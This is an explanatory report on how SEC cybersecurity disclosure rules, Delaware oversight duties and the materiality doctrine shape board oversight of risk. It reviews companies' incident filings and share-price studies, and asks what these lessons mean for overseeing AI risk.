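# What cybersecurity disclosure rules reveal about board oversight of AI risk

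## What is a board supposed to do about risk, and why compare AI with cybersecurity?

A board of directors is the small group of people with final legal authority over a company. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and supervise how that person runs the business. The directors' job includes overseeing risk. They must make sure that management runs systems for spotting and handling serious dangers, and they must act on the warnings those systems produce.

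In the United States, cybersecurity is the best-documented example of a risk that directors must oversee even though many of them cannot judge it themselves. Since December 2023, federal rules have required public companies to report important cyber incidents within days and to describe each year how their boards oversee cyber risk. Boards are now in a similar position with artificial intelligence. How much of the experience with cybersecurity applies to AI depends first on how a board learns about a technical risk.

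### How a board learns about a risk

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets the duties of most of their directors. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". In a large company, the chief executive and other officers make the daily decisions under the board's direction. Directors usually have other jobs and meet several times a year. The board keeps the biggest decisions for itself. According to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to directors' duties, these include long-term strategy and hiring and firing executives. A majority of shareholders can usually vote directors out, but shareholders cannot give managers orders, and any rights they have to oversee operations are "attenuated", according to a textbook on Open Casebook.

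Boards divide their work among committees. An audit committee oversees financial reporting, for example, and some boards have a separate committee for risk or technology. A Delaware board can give a committee of one or more directors nearly all of the board's powers, with exceptions such as changing the bylaws. A committee can spend two hours on a subject that the full board would cover in ten minutes. But its members are directors too and mostly hear from the same people as the rest of the board, so the committee doesn't get an independent view of the company.

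For a technical risk, those people are almost always the managers whom the board is supervising. Suppose an engineer at a hospital chain discovers that a server full of patient records lacks a security update. The engineer tells a supervisor, who may or may not tell the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for the company's cybersecurity. The CISO decides whether to include the problem in the quarterly presentation to the audit committee. The chief executive or the company's lawyers may review that presentation before any director sees it, and the committee's chair then gives the full board a short summary. Several people in this chain have a reason to make the problem look small, because it reflects on their own work. They also have a legitimate reason to leave things out, because the board doesn't have time to hear about every unpatched server.

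Delaware law allows this dependence. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. It gives the same protection to directors who rely on outside experts, if the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the experts' competence. The State of Delaware adds that directors should review what managers give them "critically and not accept it blindly". Courts intervene only for gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful director would do, and a company's charter can free directors from paying damages even for that. A charter cannot excuse disloyalty, so shareholders who sue over failed oversight have to bring a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 Delaware case, and allege that the directors acted in bad faith.

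A director who cannot read code can still do a lot of critical review. They can notice that the same repair has been "in progress" for three quarters running, or ask who on the security team disagrees with the presentation. The board can also hire its own expert. Omissions are harder to deal with than weak answers, because a director will rarely think to ask about a danger that nobody put on the agenda.

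### What a public company has to publish

A public company is one whose shares ordinary investors can trade, typically on a stock exchange. In return for access to those investors' money, it must regularly publish information about itself under rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets and enforces.

The main document is Form 10-K, the annual report. *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, from the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, describes it as a detailed picture of the company's business, risks and results. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify its accuracy. The SEC decides which topics a company must cover, and its staff may send comments, but the agency does not vouch for the contents. One part of the form lists the company's most significant risks, generally in order of importance. In practice, companies use that list to describe the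 risks but not their response. The SEC wanted more for cybersecurity, so a rule called Item 106 requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk and what the board and management each do.

Companies must report some events before the next annual report. They do this on Form 8-K, a short report due within four business days for most kinds of event, as the same office explains in *How to Read an 8-K*. The form has numbered items for different events. Companies report a cyber incident under Item 1.05 once they decide it is material, and the four days run from that decision. Item 8.01 is for anything else a company considers important that no other item covers, and companies also use it to report cyber incidents voluntarily.

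### What "material" means

Much of this system depends on the word "material," which the U.S. Supreme Court defined in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from its founder's family and placed five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. It then proposed to acquire all of TSC's assets in exchange for National shares and warrants. A TSC shareholder sued, claiming that the document sent to shareholders before the vote had left out facts about how much control National already had.

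A lower court had ruled for the shareholder because it considered a fact material if a reasonable shareholder "might" find it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information" without informing them any better. It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important. In other words, the missing fact must have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". On the question of control, the Court noted that TSC's shareholders already knew about the 34% stake and the five nominees, so it was far from obvious that a few more details would have altered that mix.

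The SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, cited the worry about avalanches in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* when he ordered a review of the agency's main body of disclosure rules, which includes Item 106. He invited public comments until April 13, 2026.

The *TSC Industries* standard works well enough for events that have already happened, but it is harder to apply to risks, because the event may never happen. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that problem in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, and from September 1976 it was in contact with a larger company, Combustion Engineering, about a merger. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978, its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. People who sold their shares between the first denial and the merger announcement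 sued Basic and its directors.

Basic argued that merger talks are not material until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected this rule because, although managers could follow it easily, it could leave out information that investors would care about. For uncertain events, the Court adopted a test that balances how probable the event is and how large it would be in light of the company's activity as a whole. An unlikely event can therefore be material if it is large enough. The Court agreed with an earlier judge that the sale of a small company, which in effect ends the company, can become material at an earlier stage than lesser deals, even though most such talks probably fail.

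Suppose a furniture maker is worth $500 million, and its managers see a one-in-ten chance of losing their largest customer, which would reduce the company's value by $200 million. Multiplying the two gives a weighted loss of $20 million, or 4% of the company's value. In the same week, a warehouse flood destroys $1 million of stock, or 0.2%. A reasonable investor would much rather hear about the possible loss of the customer, even though the flood has happened and the customer will probably stay. The multiplication is only an aid to thinking. The Court set no formula or percentage and left the answer to the facts of each case.

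Someone at the company therefore has to estimate both numbers, usually quickly and with poor information. For a cyber incident or an AI failure, that person is again likely to depend on the technical staff.

### Two ways to sue

In *Basic*, investors sued the company, saying it had misled them. The harm in such a case is that people bought or sold at a bad price. The defendants are usually the company and its leaders, and any damages go to the investors, who have to show that a statement was misleading about something material.

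In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers, for harm done to the company. If they win, the money goes to the company. A Caremark claim is normally a derivative suit.

The two suits test different things. Suppose the furniture maker's board never discussed cybersecurity, and thieves then stole the customer database. If the company had made no misleading statements about its security, investors would have a weak claim under *Basic*, but a derivative suit might have a chance. If instead the board was diligent but executives described the company's defences as excellent while knowing they were not, the investors would have the better case. So a successful investor suit doesn't show how well the board oversaw risk, and a company can be candid with investors about risks its board has neglected.

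### Why cybersecurity is the closest precedent

Boards have always overseen work they do not fully understand. Few directors of a drug company, for example, could run a clinical trial. Cybersecurity resembles AI more closely than most such work because the technology changes so quickly. An attack method or a defence can be out of date within a year or two, and so can what a director learned about it in a previous job. Directors also cannot inspect a network by walking through it as they would a factory, and one with many vulnerabilities can look the same to them as a secure one.

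Cybersecurity also has its own disclosure rules, and companies have been filing under them for three years. The comparison with AI can therefore rest on evidence as well as analogy, because anyone can look up which incidents companies reported, how soon and in how much detail, and what they wrote about their boards.

The filings also make it possible to measure consequences. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers all 54 reports filed under Item 1.05 up to November 12, 2025, which came from 36 companies. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07% between the trading day before the report and the fifth trading day after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. These figures are rough because the sample is small, reactions varied widely, and Block did not subtract overall market movements. Still, they give directors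 a starting point for estimating what a serious cyber incident tends to cost shareholders.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system contributes to mass casualties or very large damage, most of it suffered by people outside the company. Cyber incidents happen all the time, and companies, insurers and investigators can count them and add up the losses. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so a board can only guess at both parts of the test in *Basic*. One competent adviser could tell the board that the yearly probability is one in a hundred and another that it is one in a million, and the board would have no past losses to check either estimate against.

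The question of who gets hurt may be even more serious. Cyber incidents harm outsiders too, such as patients whose records are stolen, but the company is normally a victim itself and suffers much of the loss. In an AI catastrophe, the company's own product would help cause the harm, and others would suffer most of it. Materiality takes little account of that difference. If the furniture maker in the earlier example had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a factory explosion that would bankrupt it, its shareholders could lose at most the company's $500 million value, so the weighted loss would be $500,000, or 0.1% of that value. That figure is the same whether the explosion would kill three people or destroy the town. One could reply that investors who own shares in many companies would care about the town, or that any threat to a company's survival deserves extra weight, as the U.S. Supreme Court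 suggested about mergers. Even so, the test measures the danger to an investment, and harm to everyone else counts only indirectly.

Company size adds to the problem. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), investors briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. A $1 billion loss would be 0.05% of $2 trillion. An AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, could have an incident that alarmed safety researchers across the field and still argue that it was not material.

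This applies mainly to AI developers. For a bank or retailer that only uses AI, the likely problems are wrong decisions, leaked data and angry customers. These happen often enough to be counted, and the company bears part of the harm, so the comparison with cybersecurity works much better.

Finally, the SEC's reporting rules are for public companies, and some AI developers are private, though this is changing fast. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on November 19 and has yet to file its first Form 10-K. OpenAI remains private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*), and *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected date. Directors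 of a private company still owe it duties under state law, and its shareholders can still bring a derivative suit. But the company files no Form 10-K or Form 8-K, so outsiders have far less information for judging what its board is doing.

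## How do the SEC's cyber disclosure rules work, and why do some want them repealed?

For twelve years before the current rules, the SEC relied on guidance. Its staff told companies in 2011 that existing disclosure rules could require them to reveal cyber incidents, though none of those rules mentioned the subject. The commissioners expanded that advice in 2018. SEC staff found that some incidents covered in the press were missing from the companies' filings, and companies that did report incidents gave very different amounts of detail.

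The SEC proposed specific rules in March 2022, received more than 150 comment letters, and adopted a reduced version on July 26, 2023. The SEC (2023) explained its reasons for each change in *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure*. Commissioners adopted the rules by a vote of 3 to 2, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023), and the argument over them has continued since.

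### From discovery to Form 8-K

Item 1.05 covers any "cybersecurity incident", which the SEC defined broadly as an unauthorized event on a company's information systems, or a series of related ones, that jeopardizes the systems or the information in them. An incident doesn't require an attacker, so it counts if an employee accidentally exposes customer data to outsiders. A break-in at a cloud provider that stores the company's data also counts, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by outsourcing all its computing.

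The four-day clock starts when the company decides that an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, so the rule also requires the company to decide "without unreasonable delay". Suppose the security team at a hospital chain discovers on a Monday that someone has copied patient records. Investigators spend more than two weeks working out how many records were copied and whose they were, and on the Thursday of the third week executives decide that the incident is material. The report is due the following Wednesday, 23 days after discovery. The deadline would be the same even if the intruder had been in the network for six months before the discovery.

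The SEC expected gaps like this. It thought most companies would be unable to judge materiality on the day they found an incident, and that by the time they could, they would already have most of the information the report requires. Its examples of unreasonable delay mostly involve stalling. A board committee responsible for the decision can't put off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene. A company can't rewrite its procedures during an incident to give itself longer. Nor can it wait for complete information if it already knows enough to see that the incident is material, for instance because intruders took large quantities of its most important data.

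Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company took too long to decide that an incident was material. The SEC's 2022 proposal would have required companies to disclose when they discovered the incident, but the final rule requires only the "material aspects" of its timing, which may not include the discovery date.

The report can be short. The company describes the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope, and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. The SEC declined to set a dollar threshold because damage to a company's reputation can be material even when it is hard to measure. It also said that a theft of information might be material because it harms customers or other people, but only if that harm affects the company. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

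If some of the required information is not available in time, the company says so in the report and files an amendment within four business days of getting it. It does not have to amend the report for every later development.

A company can postpone the report if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Neither a police investigation nor a company's belief that publicity would help the attacker is enough by itself. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to 60 days for national security reasons only, bringing the total to 120. Any further extension would have to come from the SEC.

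Missing the reporting deadline does not by itself count as fraud under the SEC's main antifraud rule, and a late company can keep using a shorter form to register new securities for sale. These protections do not cover misleading statements in the report.

### The yearly description of oversight

Item 1.05 applies only after a cybersecurity incident, while Item 106 applies every year to nearly every company that files a Form 10-K, starting with fiscal years that ended on or after December 15, 2023.

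A company has to describe any processes it has for assessing, identifying and managing material cyber risks, in enough detail for a reasonable investor to understand them. It should say whether those processes are part of its wider risk management, whether it uses outside assessors or auditors, and whether it has a way to spot risks from its suppliers. It also has to say whether cyber risks have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to.

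The other part requires the company to describe the board's oversight of cyber risk, identify any committee responsible for it, and explain how the board or committee learns about the risks. The company must also describe management's role. That description should cover which managers are responsible, what relevant expertise they have, how they keep track of incidents, and whether they report to the board.

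For the hospital chain, Item 106 would show investors how the CISO reports to the audit committee, but not what the CISO tells it. The company could truthfully write that the CISO briefs the committee every quarter, and investors still wouldn't know whether the briefings were candid or whether any director had asked a hard question. The rule also doesn't require the board to do anything. The SEC said its purpose was to inform investors, "not to influence whether and how companies manage" cybersecurity risk.

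### What the SEC dropped

The final rules are narrower than the proposal in most respects.

| Subject | March 2022 proposal | July 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of an incident report | When the company discovered the incident, whether it is continuing, what happened to any data, progress of repairs | Material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing; material impact on the company |
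| Time allowed to decide materiality | "As soon as reasonably practicable" | "Without unreasonable delay" |
| Delay for national security or public safety | None | Up to 120 days, if the Attorney General asks |
| Later information | Updates in quarterly and annual reports | Amended Form 8-K |
| Small incidents that add up | Report them once they are material in total | No separate requirement, but a series of related incidents can count as one |
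| The board | Oversight, responsible committee, how the board hears about risks, how often it discusses them, how it considers them in strategy | The first three only |
| The CISO | Whether the company has one, whom that person reports to, and their expertise | Only the general description of responsible managers and their expertise |
| Directors' cyber expertise | Disclose any | Nothing |

The SEC made most of its cuts to the incident report because of fears that details would help attackers. But it dropped the requirement to add up small incidents because companies said they had far too many to track in case the total became material. Under the final definition, many small intrusions by one attacker can still count as a single incident, and so can attacks by several people who exploit the same flaw. A run of unrelated minor incidents does not trigger a report, even though it might indicate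 weak defences.

For board oversight, the most important requirement the SEC cut from its proposal concerned directors' expertise. Item 407(j) would have required a company to disclose any cybersecurity expertise on its board, both in its annual report and in the documents it sends shareholders before they elect directors. The SEC did not define expertise but listed signs of it, such as past jobs and certifications. Under the proposal, a director whom the company identified as an expert would have had no greater duties or liability than the others.

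Supporters said shareholders needed to know which directors had cybersecurity expertise in order to vote on them. Opponents replied that boards face changing risks and need directors with broad judgment more than a specialist in one risk. They also expected the disclosure rule to push companies to appoint experts, who were in short supply, because few companies would want to admit that they had none. Some worried that hackers or foreign governments would target the directors named as experts. The SEC's own Investor Advisory Committee supported the other governance disclosures but recommended that the agency reconsider the one on directors' expertise.

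The SEC dropped the proposed requirement to disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise. It concluded that managers mostly design and run effective cyber defences, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy "often effectively oversee" that work without technical expertise, as they do with other sophisticated technical matters. It added that investors could make sound decisions without the information, and that a company that thought its board needed such expertise would probably mention it under Item 106 anyway.

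As a result, a company has to describe the expertise of the managers who brief the board but not of the directors they brief. The SEC's main reason for dropping the director requirement is an empirical claim about how well non-experts oversee specialists, and the requirement would have provided some of the evidence needed to test it.

### The May 2024 statement

Item 1.05 took effect for most companies on December 18, 2023, and for smaller ones the following June. Some companies filed under it before deciding whether an incident was material, and others filed while stating that they expected no material impact. They were probably being cautious, but their filings meant investors could no longer assume an Item 1.05 report was about a serious incident.

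On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC division that reviews companies' filings, published a statement to correct this. Item 1.05 was for incidents a company had determined to be material, and he encouraged companies to use Item 8.01 for voluntary reports of other incidents. As Consumer Reports' *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) explains, a company that did not yet know whether an incident was material could wait to file under Item 1.05 until it had decided.

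A company that voluntarily reports an incident under Item 8.01 must still file under Item 1.05 within four business days if it later decides that the incident is material. Until then, it can say as much or as little as it likes, provided that what it says isn't misleading. The statement therefore made an Item 1.05 filing a clearer signal that an incident is material, but it moved early, uncertain reports to Item 8.01, which has no deadline or required contents.

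### The case against Item 1.05

In May 2025 the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) and four banking associations asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. Their *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) gave six grounds, which the groups repeated and extended in April 2026 in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026).

Much of the case for repeal concerns secrecy during an attack. Financial institutions must already report cyber incidents confidentially to the federal government under at least ten separate requirements. Confidentiality gives officials time to assess the threat and warn other potential victims before the attackers know they have been detected. A public report can cut that time short. Congress also chose confidentiality in a 2022 law that will require critical infrastructure operators to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security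 Agency within 72 hours.

The SEC had considered this objection in 2023. It accepted that a public report might tip off an attacker but thought investors' need for timely information justified the risk, especially as companies could leave out technical details. Confidential reports help the government respond, but investors don't see them.

Consumer Reports and three other advocacy groups answered the petition in July 2025. They argued that a company allowed to wait until it had dealt with an incident could keep investors uninformed for months or years. They pointed to the attacks on SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare, which became public well before the companies had finished their repairs. The repairs and criminal investigations still went ahead, so publicity need not stop a response, though it may still have done harm. The groups also cited a survey in which only 28% of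 companies hit by ransomware had called law enforcement, so most had no police investigation to protect. Banks are probably not typical, since they have to tell their regulators.

The petitioners make a more specific complaint about the Attorney General's power to delay disclosure. A company that wants a delay has to contact the FBI or another agency promptly once it decides an incident is material, and give detailed information while it is still working out what happened. Officials then have to decide before the four days run out. SIFMA notes that most state data-breach laws have broader exceptions for law enforcement. This criticism seems fair, but it is a better reason to widen the exception than to repeal the rules.

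The petition also argues that criminals use the rule to put pressure on the companies they extort. It cites a case from November 2023, when the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its own victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the gang's attack. However, AlphV complained about a month before any company had to comply with Item 1.05. Even with the rule in force, a gang would not normally know whether or when its victim had decided that the attack was material.

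Consumer Reports argues that a gang's threat to complain to the SEC is empty. If the attack is immaterial, the company has nothing to report, and if it is material, the company has to report it whatever the gang does. That argument is a little too simple, because companies are often unsure whether an attack is material, and a complaint could bring an unwelcome inquiry. But a gang that has stolen a company's data or locked its computers can already make far more powerful threats.

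The petitioners also say that early reports commit companies to statements about facts that are still changing, and that shareholders' lawyers or insurers can later use those statements against the companies. Consumer Reports cited a security executive who knew of no lawsuit arising from the disclosure rules as of February 2025. That was only 14 months after the rules took effect, so it is weak evidence either way. The rules reduce this risk somewhat by letting a company state which facts it doesn't yet know.

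The disagreement is mainly about what companies would do without the rule. SIFMA argues that investors would lose little, because companies would still have to cover material cyber risks in their regular reports and could announce incidents under Item 8.01. The groups point out that companies have already started moving to Item 8.01, and that Item 1.05 filings fell by more than half in 2025. But Gerding's statement was meant to produce some of that fall, and Item 8.01 is voluntary. Repeal would roughly restore the situation before 2023, when the SEC found companies' reporting patchy. The petitioners would need to show that companies would behave differently this time. The move to Item 8.01 doesn't show that, because companies made it while Item 1.05 still required them to report material incidents.

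### The case against Item 106

The 2025 petition asked the SEC to repeal only the incident-reporting rules. The April 2026 letter asked it to repeal Item 106 as well. The letter's main objection is that the rule singles out one kind of risk. Commissioner Mark Uyeda made the same complaint when the SEC adopted the rules, saying they "swing a hammer at the current regime" and create obligations that exist for no other topic. SIFMA adds that SEC Chairman Atkins declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI risks, and asks the SEC to treat cybersecurity the same way.

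The banking groups also say that companies' descriptions under Item 106 have become so similar that investors learn little from them. They say the descriptions also help attackers, for example by identifying officers whom a criminal might impersonate in a fake email. These complaints are in tension, but both could be true, since an officer's job title could help a fraudster without being useful to an investor.

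There is little evidence that disclosing cyber risks helps hackers much. The SEC cited a 2018 study by Li, No and Wang of the cyber risks companies had described in earlier filings, which found no support for the claim that such disclosure gives hackers a roadmap. The SEC acknowledged that research on those earlier disclosures might not apply to mandatory ones.

If the SEC won't repeal Item 106, the groups want a shorter version. Companies would still describe how they fit cyber risk into their overall risk management and strategy, and how the board oversees it, but only to the extent that this is material. They would no longer list specific processes. Uyeda has also suggested streamlining Item 106, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

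### Where the SEC's review stands

The banking groups wrote their April 2026 letter in response to the review of Regulation S-K that Atkins had ordered in January. Item 1.05 is part of Form 8-K, not Regulation S-K, but the groups asked the SEC to address it together with Item 106.

The agency has since moved quickly on other subjects, as the head of its corporate disclosure division promised in February, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Enhancements to Registered Offering Framework and Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that in May the agency proposed matching companies' reporting duties more closely to their size and maturity. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) followed in June. On November 13 the SEC (2026) proposed simpler rules on executive pay, under which a company would in most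 cases have to detail the pay of two executives instead of five or more.

As of early December 2026, the SEC does not seem to have proposed changing or repealing Item 106 or Item 1.05, so both apparently remain in force. It is hard to guess from the SEC's other proposals what it would do with them, since it has proposed to repeal the climate rules but only to trim the pay rules.

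## What have companies' incident reports told investors?

Few public companies have reported a material cyber incident. Block found 36 that had done so under Item 1.05 by November 2025, well under 1% of the thousands of companies that file Form 8-K. More companies have reported incidents voluntarily under Item 8.01.

### How many companies have filed

The law firm Debevoise tracks these filings. Its *Lessons Learned* (2025) covers the first year, in which 26 companies used Item 1.05. Seventeen of them filed before May 21, 2024, when SEC staff issued a statement asking companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. The other nine filed between then and the end of the year. The number of companies using Item 8.01 rose from six in the months of 2024 before the statement to 28 after it.

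Several others have counted the same filings. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) gives the law firm's own figures, and Morrison's *Form 8-K Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (2025) repeats figures from another firm, Wilson Sonsini. In *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, Ostertág and Stanek collected Item 1.05 filings to study share prices, as Block did. In *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026), Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues used a language model to find cyber incidents under any item of the form. The website ComplianceHub reports what Debevoise's tracker showed on May 21, 2026.

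| Who counted | Period | Unit | Item 1.05 | Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debevoise | December 2023 to December 2024 | Companies | 26 | 34 |
| Greenberg Traurig | April 2024 to early 2025 | Companies | 15 | 26 |
| Wilson Sonsini, in Morrison | December 2023 to January 2025 | Filings | About 41 | About 34 |
| Ostertág and Stanek | December 2023 to June 2025 | Filings | 48 | Not counted |
| Block | December 2023 to November 2025 | Filings | 54 | Not counted |
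| Debevoise's tracker, in ComplianceHub | To May 2026 | Companies | 29 | 50 |
| Dolphin and colleagues | January 2022 to June 2026 | Filings | 48 | Not given separately |

The counts differ mostly because some are of companies and others are of filings. About a third of the companies in Wilson Sonsini's sample filed more than one Form 8-K about the same incident. Ostertág and Stanek list 48 filings from 34 companies. Of those companies, 26 had filed by the end of 2024, which matches Debevoise's number, and the other eight filed in the first half of 2025. Greenberg Traurig's count is lower mainly because it starts in April 2024 and misses the first few months.

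The tracker's figure of 29 companies can't be the total since December 2023, because 34 companies had already filed by June 2025. The tracker must leave some of them out, so its 29-to-50 split is only a rough guide to how companies choose between the two items.

Dolphin and colleagues found 309 filings about cyber incidents, only 48 of which used Item 1.05. This count needs the most care to interpret because the item did not exist for almost the first two years of the sample. Once it existed, about a third of the filings used it, compared with about one in six across the whole sample.

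If 48 filings are a third of the total after the rule, then companies made roughly 145 cyber filings in the two and a half years after it took effect, and about 165 in the two years before. On those figures, the rule did not increase the number of incidents that companies reported on Form 8-K. The figures are uncertain, though. The language model had to quote a supporting passage from the filing for each label, but when a stronger model checked a sample covering all kinds of corporate events, it rated only about 73% of the labels correct. The number of serious attacks also changes from year to year, and nobody knows how many companies would have reported without the rule.

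### What companies disclosed

An investor reading an Item 1.05 report mainly wants to know how badly the incident will hurt the company. Most early reports did not help much with that. Of Debevoise's 26 companies, seven described a material impact in their first report and two more did so in an amendment. The other 17 had not described one by February 2025.

The staff statement seems to have improved this. Only two of 17 companies described a material impact at the outset before the statement, compared with five of nine afterwards. The numbers are small, but they fit the staff's aim of fewer, more serious filings under Item 1.05.

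Companies disclosed more about what had happened than about what it would cost. Seventeen of the 26 reported that the incident had disrupted their operations. In 14 cases, the company's own efforts to contain or repair the damage caused at least part of the disruption. Twenty reported that intruders had accessed or taken data, but only six specified the kind of data in their first report. Nine added that detail in an amendment, so at least five never provided it. No company disclosed paying a ransom.

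The reports were thin partly because companies filed quickly. The median time from detecting an incident to filing was 4.5 business days, and nearly half the companies filed within four. A few took much longer, which raised the average to 7.88 days. Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024), which covered the first 11 companies to file, found that companies were filing before they had worked out the financial effects. The rule didn't require this speed, since the four-day deadline runs from when a company decides that an incident is material. Companies and their lawyers probably thought that filing late was riskier than filing with little detail.

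These times can't show whether companies generally decide on materiality without unreasonable delay, because they cover only companies that ended up filing under Item 1.05. A company that spent three months deciding that an incident was immaterial would not appear in the figures.

The clothing company V.F. Corporation was one of the first to file, in December 2023. It told investors that "the full scope, nature and impact of the incident are not yet known". Three weeks later, SEC staff wrote to ask for an amendment describing the operations affected and all material impacts, including any on the company's reputation and its relations with suppliers. V.F. amended the report on January 18, 2024, adding detail about the incident but naming no further material impacts.

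Staff had a more basic disagreement with AT&T. In July 2024 the company reported under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen the call and text records of nearly all its customers, but said it had not yet determined whether the incident was likely to materially affect its finances. Staff asked why, in that case, AT&T had used Item 1.05. AT&T argued that an incident could be material even if the company had no material impact to disclose. Staff rejected this argument in an unusually long letter.

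The staff's position is consistent with the rule. It also means that a theft affecting nearly every customer of one of the largest US phone companies might not belong under Item 1.05 if the company expected no harm to itself.

### Incidents that stay under Item 8.01

Companies that report an incident under Item 8.01 have rarely followed up with a report under Item 1.05. Vaquill's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure (Item 1.05 8-K)*, a guide from a legal software company, reports that only five companies on Debevoise's tracker had used both items by May 2026, always in that order. Most of the other incidents may have been minor, or some companies may use a voluntary report to look open while they avoid deciding whether an incident is material. The filings alone don't show which explanation is right.

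In March 2026, a cyberattack on the medical device maker Stryker disrupted its order processing, manufacturing and shipments worldwide and wiped remote devices running Windows, according to Insurance Journal's *FACTBOX-US Companies Reporting Cyber Incidents This Year* (2026). Stryker reported the attack under Item 8.01 on March 11, saying it had not yet determined whether a material impact was likely, and published an update on its operations the next day. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide to Item 1.05, found no later filing from Stryker under that item.

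Stryker may have had a good reason. If a factory stops for two weeks and then catches up on its orders, the company might lose little over the year. But a company that decides an incident is immaterial doesn't have to report that decision or explain it, so investors have to guess. Other companies have judged materiality differently. In July 2026 the drug company Amgen used Item 1.05 to report an incident that exposed patients' health information and proprietary data.

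### Change Healthcare

The attack on Change Healthcare is a useful case to follow because its effects were enormous and the company's owner, UnitedHealth, filed three reports about it. Change Healthcare handles claims and payments for a large part of the US health system, and UnitedHealth is one of the country's biggest companies. Ostertág and Stanek's list of filings includes the three Item 1.05 reports, dated February 22, March 8 and April 24, 2024.

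UnitedHealth filed the first report one day after it found the intruder. It suspected attackers linked to a foreign government, and it had not determined that the incident was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. The suspicion was wrong, and UnitedHealth later attributed the attack to a cybercrime group. Debevoise found only one correction of this kind among the 26 companies.

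The size of the theft took longer to emerge. On April 22, two months after the first report, UnitedHealth announced that the stolen files could cover a substantial proportion of people in America. The third report followed two days later.

Investors learned about the cost mainly from UnitedHealth's ordinary financial results. On April 16, the company reported an $872 million effect on first-quarter earnings, and it recorded further costs in later quarters. The $872 million was less than 1% of the quarter's revenue. UnitedHealth could absorb a loss that would have ruined many smaller companies, but pharmacies, hospitals and patients were far less able to cope.

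The sequence is roughly what the SEC intended, with an early warning followed by amendments as the facts came in. But investors may learn little from an early report alone. Someone who read only UnitedHealth's first report would have known that the company had a serious problem, but would have been wrong about the culprit and had no idea of the scale.

### How share prices reacted

If investors learn something important from these reports, share prices should move. Block found an average fall of 3.07%, which suggests that investors do learn something important. Block calculated that if the reports had no effect, the chance of an average fall at least that large would be about 1%. Technology companies' shares fell about as much as others', and the only clear difference was between small companies and larger ones.

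Block's failure to subtract wider market movements seems to matter little. Ostertág and Stanek compared each company with a fund that tracks its industry. Five days after filing, the shares had fallen by an average of 3.09% and trailed the funds by 3.12 percentage points. After 20 days the gap was 4.20 points.

Repeat filings are a bigger problem. Block treated the 54 filings as 54 incidents and said UnitedHealth, Key Tronic and First American Financial had three incidents each, but UnitedHealth's three filings were all about Change Healthcare. Ostertág and Stanek also counted follow-ups separately, and every repeat filing in their list appears to be a follow-up to the company's first. A follow-up usually contains less news, and a second movement in the same company's shares is hardly independent evidence.

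Suppose Block had used only the first filing from each of the 36 companies, and the average fall and the spread had stayed the same. The result would still pass Block's test for falls alone, but it would narrowly fail the more usual test for movement in either direction. The true reaction to first filings could be larger or smaller than 3.07%, and we can't tell which from Block's results.

A separate weakness is that Block appears to have sorted companies into small and large by their market value when collecting the data, up to two years after some of the filings. If a company was worth $2.5 billion when it reported an incident and its shares then kept falling until it was worth $1.5 billion, it would count as small, and its initial fall would make small companies look worse. Some of the gap between small and large companies is probably real, since the same attack takes a bigger share of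 a small company's value, but Block's figure of 7.49% for small companies may well be too high.

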